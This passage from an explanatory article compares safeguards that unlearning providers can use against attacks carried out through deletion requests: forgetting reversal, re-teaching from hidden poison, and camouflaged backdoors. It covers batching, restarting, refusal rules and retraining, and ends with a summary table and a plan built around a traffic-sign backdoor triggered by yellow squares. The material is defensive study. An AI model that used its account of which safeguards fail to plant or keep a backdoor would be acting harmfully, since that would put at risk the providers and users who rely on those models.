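A provider that processes deletion requests in batches applies fewer updates, so earlier deletions have fewer chances to be reversed. Batching also reduces retesting. Processing the same 100 requests in ten batches of ten would require 550,000 predictions instead of 5.05 million. But batching doesn't remove poison from the retain set, and a camouflaged backdoor becomes active whether the attacker's requests are processed together or separately. Legal deadlines also limit how long a provider can wait.

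Ren and colleagues suggest going back to the original weights each time and unlearning the whole accumulated forget set. If each update removed 3% of a model's remaining ability, 20 successive updates would leave only 54% (0.97²⁰), whereas a model released after a restart has been through only one update. Restarting should also reduce forgetting reversal, since every update includes the old data. It may not prevent reversal entirely, because CATA also goes back to the original weights and one deleted class still returned for several rounds. The provider has to keep the original model and the deleted data, which conflicts with the deletion it promised. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that a random 5% of a forget set can work about as well as all of it, so the provider might be able to keep much less data. Restarting does not address undiscovered poison or camouflage.

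A provider can handle deletion requests without changing the model's weights. ICCU, Pan and Wang's method, turns each request into refusal rules, so the order of requests makes no difference and the provider can withdraw a request by deleting its rules. Because this doesn't update the weights, it can't reverse earlier forgetting or retrain the model on poisoned data. Deleting camouflage data also has no effect until the provider trains its next model. However, any backdoor that already works will keep working.

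Scheduled full retraining on screened data rules out forgetting reversal, but how well it protects against re-teaching and camouflage attacks depends on how much poison the provider finds beforehand.

Providers that apply one update after another can choose a more stable method, such as SAFER for classifiers or FIT for language models. Certified removal has the same limits as retraining. OrthoPurify can remove a backdoor from the weights.

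| Safeguard | Forgetting reversal | Re-teaching from undiscovered poison | Deletion of camouflage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | No effect | No effect | Catches some, but not clean requests | Many false alarms |
| Provider-built forget sets | No effect | No effect | No effect, but blocks tampered text | Loss of related knowledge |
| Retesting after each round | Detects it | Detects known triggers | Detects known triggers | Growing cost, and a need for deleted data |
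| Auditing the gap | Could detect it | No effect | No effect | The provider keeps the original model |
| Batching | Fewer chances for it to happen | Fewer updates on the poison | No effect | Slower response to requests |
| Restarting from the original weights | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | The provider keeps deleted data and the original model |
| Rules outside the weights | Prevents it | Prevents it until the next training run | Prevents it until the next training run | Nothing leaves the model |
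| Scheduled retraining on screened data | Prevents it | Depends on the search | Depends on the search | High cost for large models |

None of these safeguards stops re-injection. To prevent that, the provider has to control who can add new training data. The safeguards also protect only the provider's own model. Graßhoff and colleagues use the phrase "models in the dark" for models that other companies build from an earlier one, often without a clear record of where it came from. If a company fine-tuned the traffic-sign network before the provider removed the backdoor, its version may still respond to yellow squares. CNIL suggested in 2024 that providers could use contracts to make customers switch to updated versions, but a provider can make such contracts only with companies it knows about.

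For a small classifier, the most practical plan is probably to collect deletion requests for a month, search the retain set for poison, retrain from scratch and check the new network for triggers before releasing it. The search should come before the deletions because the photographs to be deleted may be the provider's best clue to the rest of the poison. If many of them contain yellow squares, for instance, the provider can look for yellow squares in the retain set.
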